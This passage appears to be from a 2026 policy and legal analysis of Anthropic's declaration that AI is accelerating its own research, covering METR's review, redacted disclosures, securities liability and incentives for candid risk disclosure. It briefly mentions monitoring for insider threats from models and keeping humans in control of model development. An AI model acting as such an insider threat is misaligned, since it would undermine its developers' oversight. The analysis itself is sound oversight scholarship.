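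The 10 November statement is therefore an affirmative declaration, but an unusual one because it is not about any existing model. The day before, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the card would have got the wrong impression of where the company thought it stood.

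Anthropic had an outside review from METR to consider between the second and third versions. METR published its findings on 5 November, after about 11 weeks of working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, which is very close to the policy's definition of a doubling. But METR's range for the speedup was about 1.3 to 3, so the acceleration could have been smaller than a doubling.

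METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the unredacted one. In the public version, Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" was accurate, but a reader could not have known how close to 2 the figure was. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

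Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings that its own determination depends on, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speedup would damage Anthropic commercially and give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. The filing omits the expected size and date of the speedup, which Anthropic could probably have published without revealing how it would achieve it.

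This declaration comes with less public evidence than those about Opus 4 or Astra, and Anthropic publicized it less. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. McCandlish had promised a report on the subject within weeks.

The practical consequences are also unclear. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical AI development work, use AI to search them for insider threats from people or models, and do more security research. It said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes in its policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also told investors that it was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI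 self-improvement threshold*.

### What investors can sue over

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was false about something important or left out a fact that buyers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated reasonably, so the banks have a reason to ask for evidence that the public can't see. But the banks are checking whether investors might lose money, and they have no special expertise in AI risk.

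SEC staff review a prospectus before the company sells shares and may ask the company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains. Anthropic first submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. But the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

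Courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned of possible security failures without revealing one it had already found. Anthropic's change on 2 November fits this rule closely. It had first told investors that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time, then admitted that this had already happened.

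Nobody outside the company and the SEC can yet say what prompted the changes. SEC questions, METR's findings or new internal results could each explain them, and the National Law Review cautions that the SEC doesn't prompt every revision. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after the offering, so outsiders may be able to find out.

The threshold determination is an opinion about the future, which makes it harder to challenge in court. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company doesn't believe it, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Anthropic would be exposed to liability if its private forecasts contradicted the determination, but probably not if it had honestly made a bad forecast.

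Investors' claims could be far larger than the fines under Senate Bill 53. Anthropic offered 980 million shares in a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to TV3's Lithuanian report *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*. If a hidden fact later came out and cut the share price by $10, buyers who still held those shares could claim up to $9.8 billion. California could fine Anthropic at most $1 million for a single misleading statement, about one ten-thousandth as much.

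Investors can also sue over exaggeration, which is relevant to the suspicion that these announcements are advertising. Many investors would welcome news that AI is doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. If Anthropic had said so without believing it, to raise its share price, people who bought shares and lost money could sue. The precautionary declarations of 2025 carried no comparable risk because companies made them in system cards and blog posts, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public.

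But this law protects people who buy shares. Someone harmed by a criminal who used Claude could not sue under it, and investors would have no claim over a danger that never affects the share price. Investors also have little power to correct the company by voting, because the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

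### Does liability encourage candour or silence?

The California suit gives companies a reason to say less about danger, since the state is using OpenAI's warnings against the company. Securities law gives them a reason to disclose more, because leaving out an important fact can be as expensive as misstating one. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how likely private evidence is to come out.

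Suppose a company's model causes an incident, and the company's losses in court are as follows (the numbers are invented). If it had warned about the danger, it loses 20, because the warnings show that it knew. If it had kept quiet, it loses 12 if its internal tests stay secret and 40 if they come out. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 40 = 14.8 on average, so keeping quiet is cheaper. Warning is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 8/28, or about 29%.

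Whistleblower protection, full reports to the AI Office, outside reviewers with unredacted access and California's rule that developers keep unredacted records all raise the chance that a misleading statement will be exposed. This can make public statements more honest even when the public never sees the evidence. These measures work less well if a company avoids running tests that would reveal a danger, because then there is no evidence to expose.

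California fines developers for departing from frameworks that they write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, though it gives other reasons for the change, and the timing does not prove that the law was the reason. Lawmakers could limit the incentive by setting minimum commitments for every framework.

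They could also protect some honest disclosures. In the United States, people suing for damages after a plane crash may not use the official accident investigators' report as evidence, which makes it easier for those involved to cooperate with the investigation. Senate Bill 53 already excuses good-faith statements about catastrophic risk that turn out to be wrong, but it does not stop a court from treating an accurate warning as proof of what the company knew. A rule for AI could keep prompt, complete test reports out of evidence while leaving companies liable for inadequate safeguards. Such a rule would have made OpenAI's warnings less useful to California as evidence, without affecting the state's use of the company's assurances about strict controls and constant oversight.
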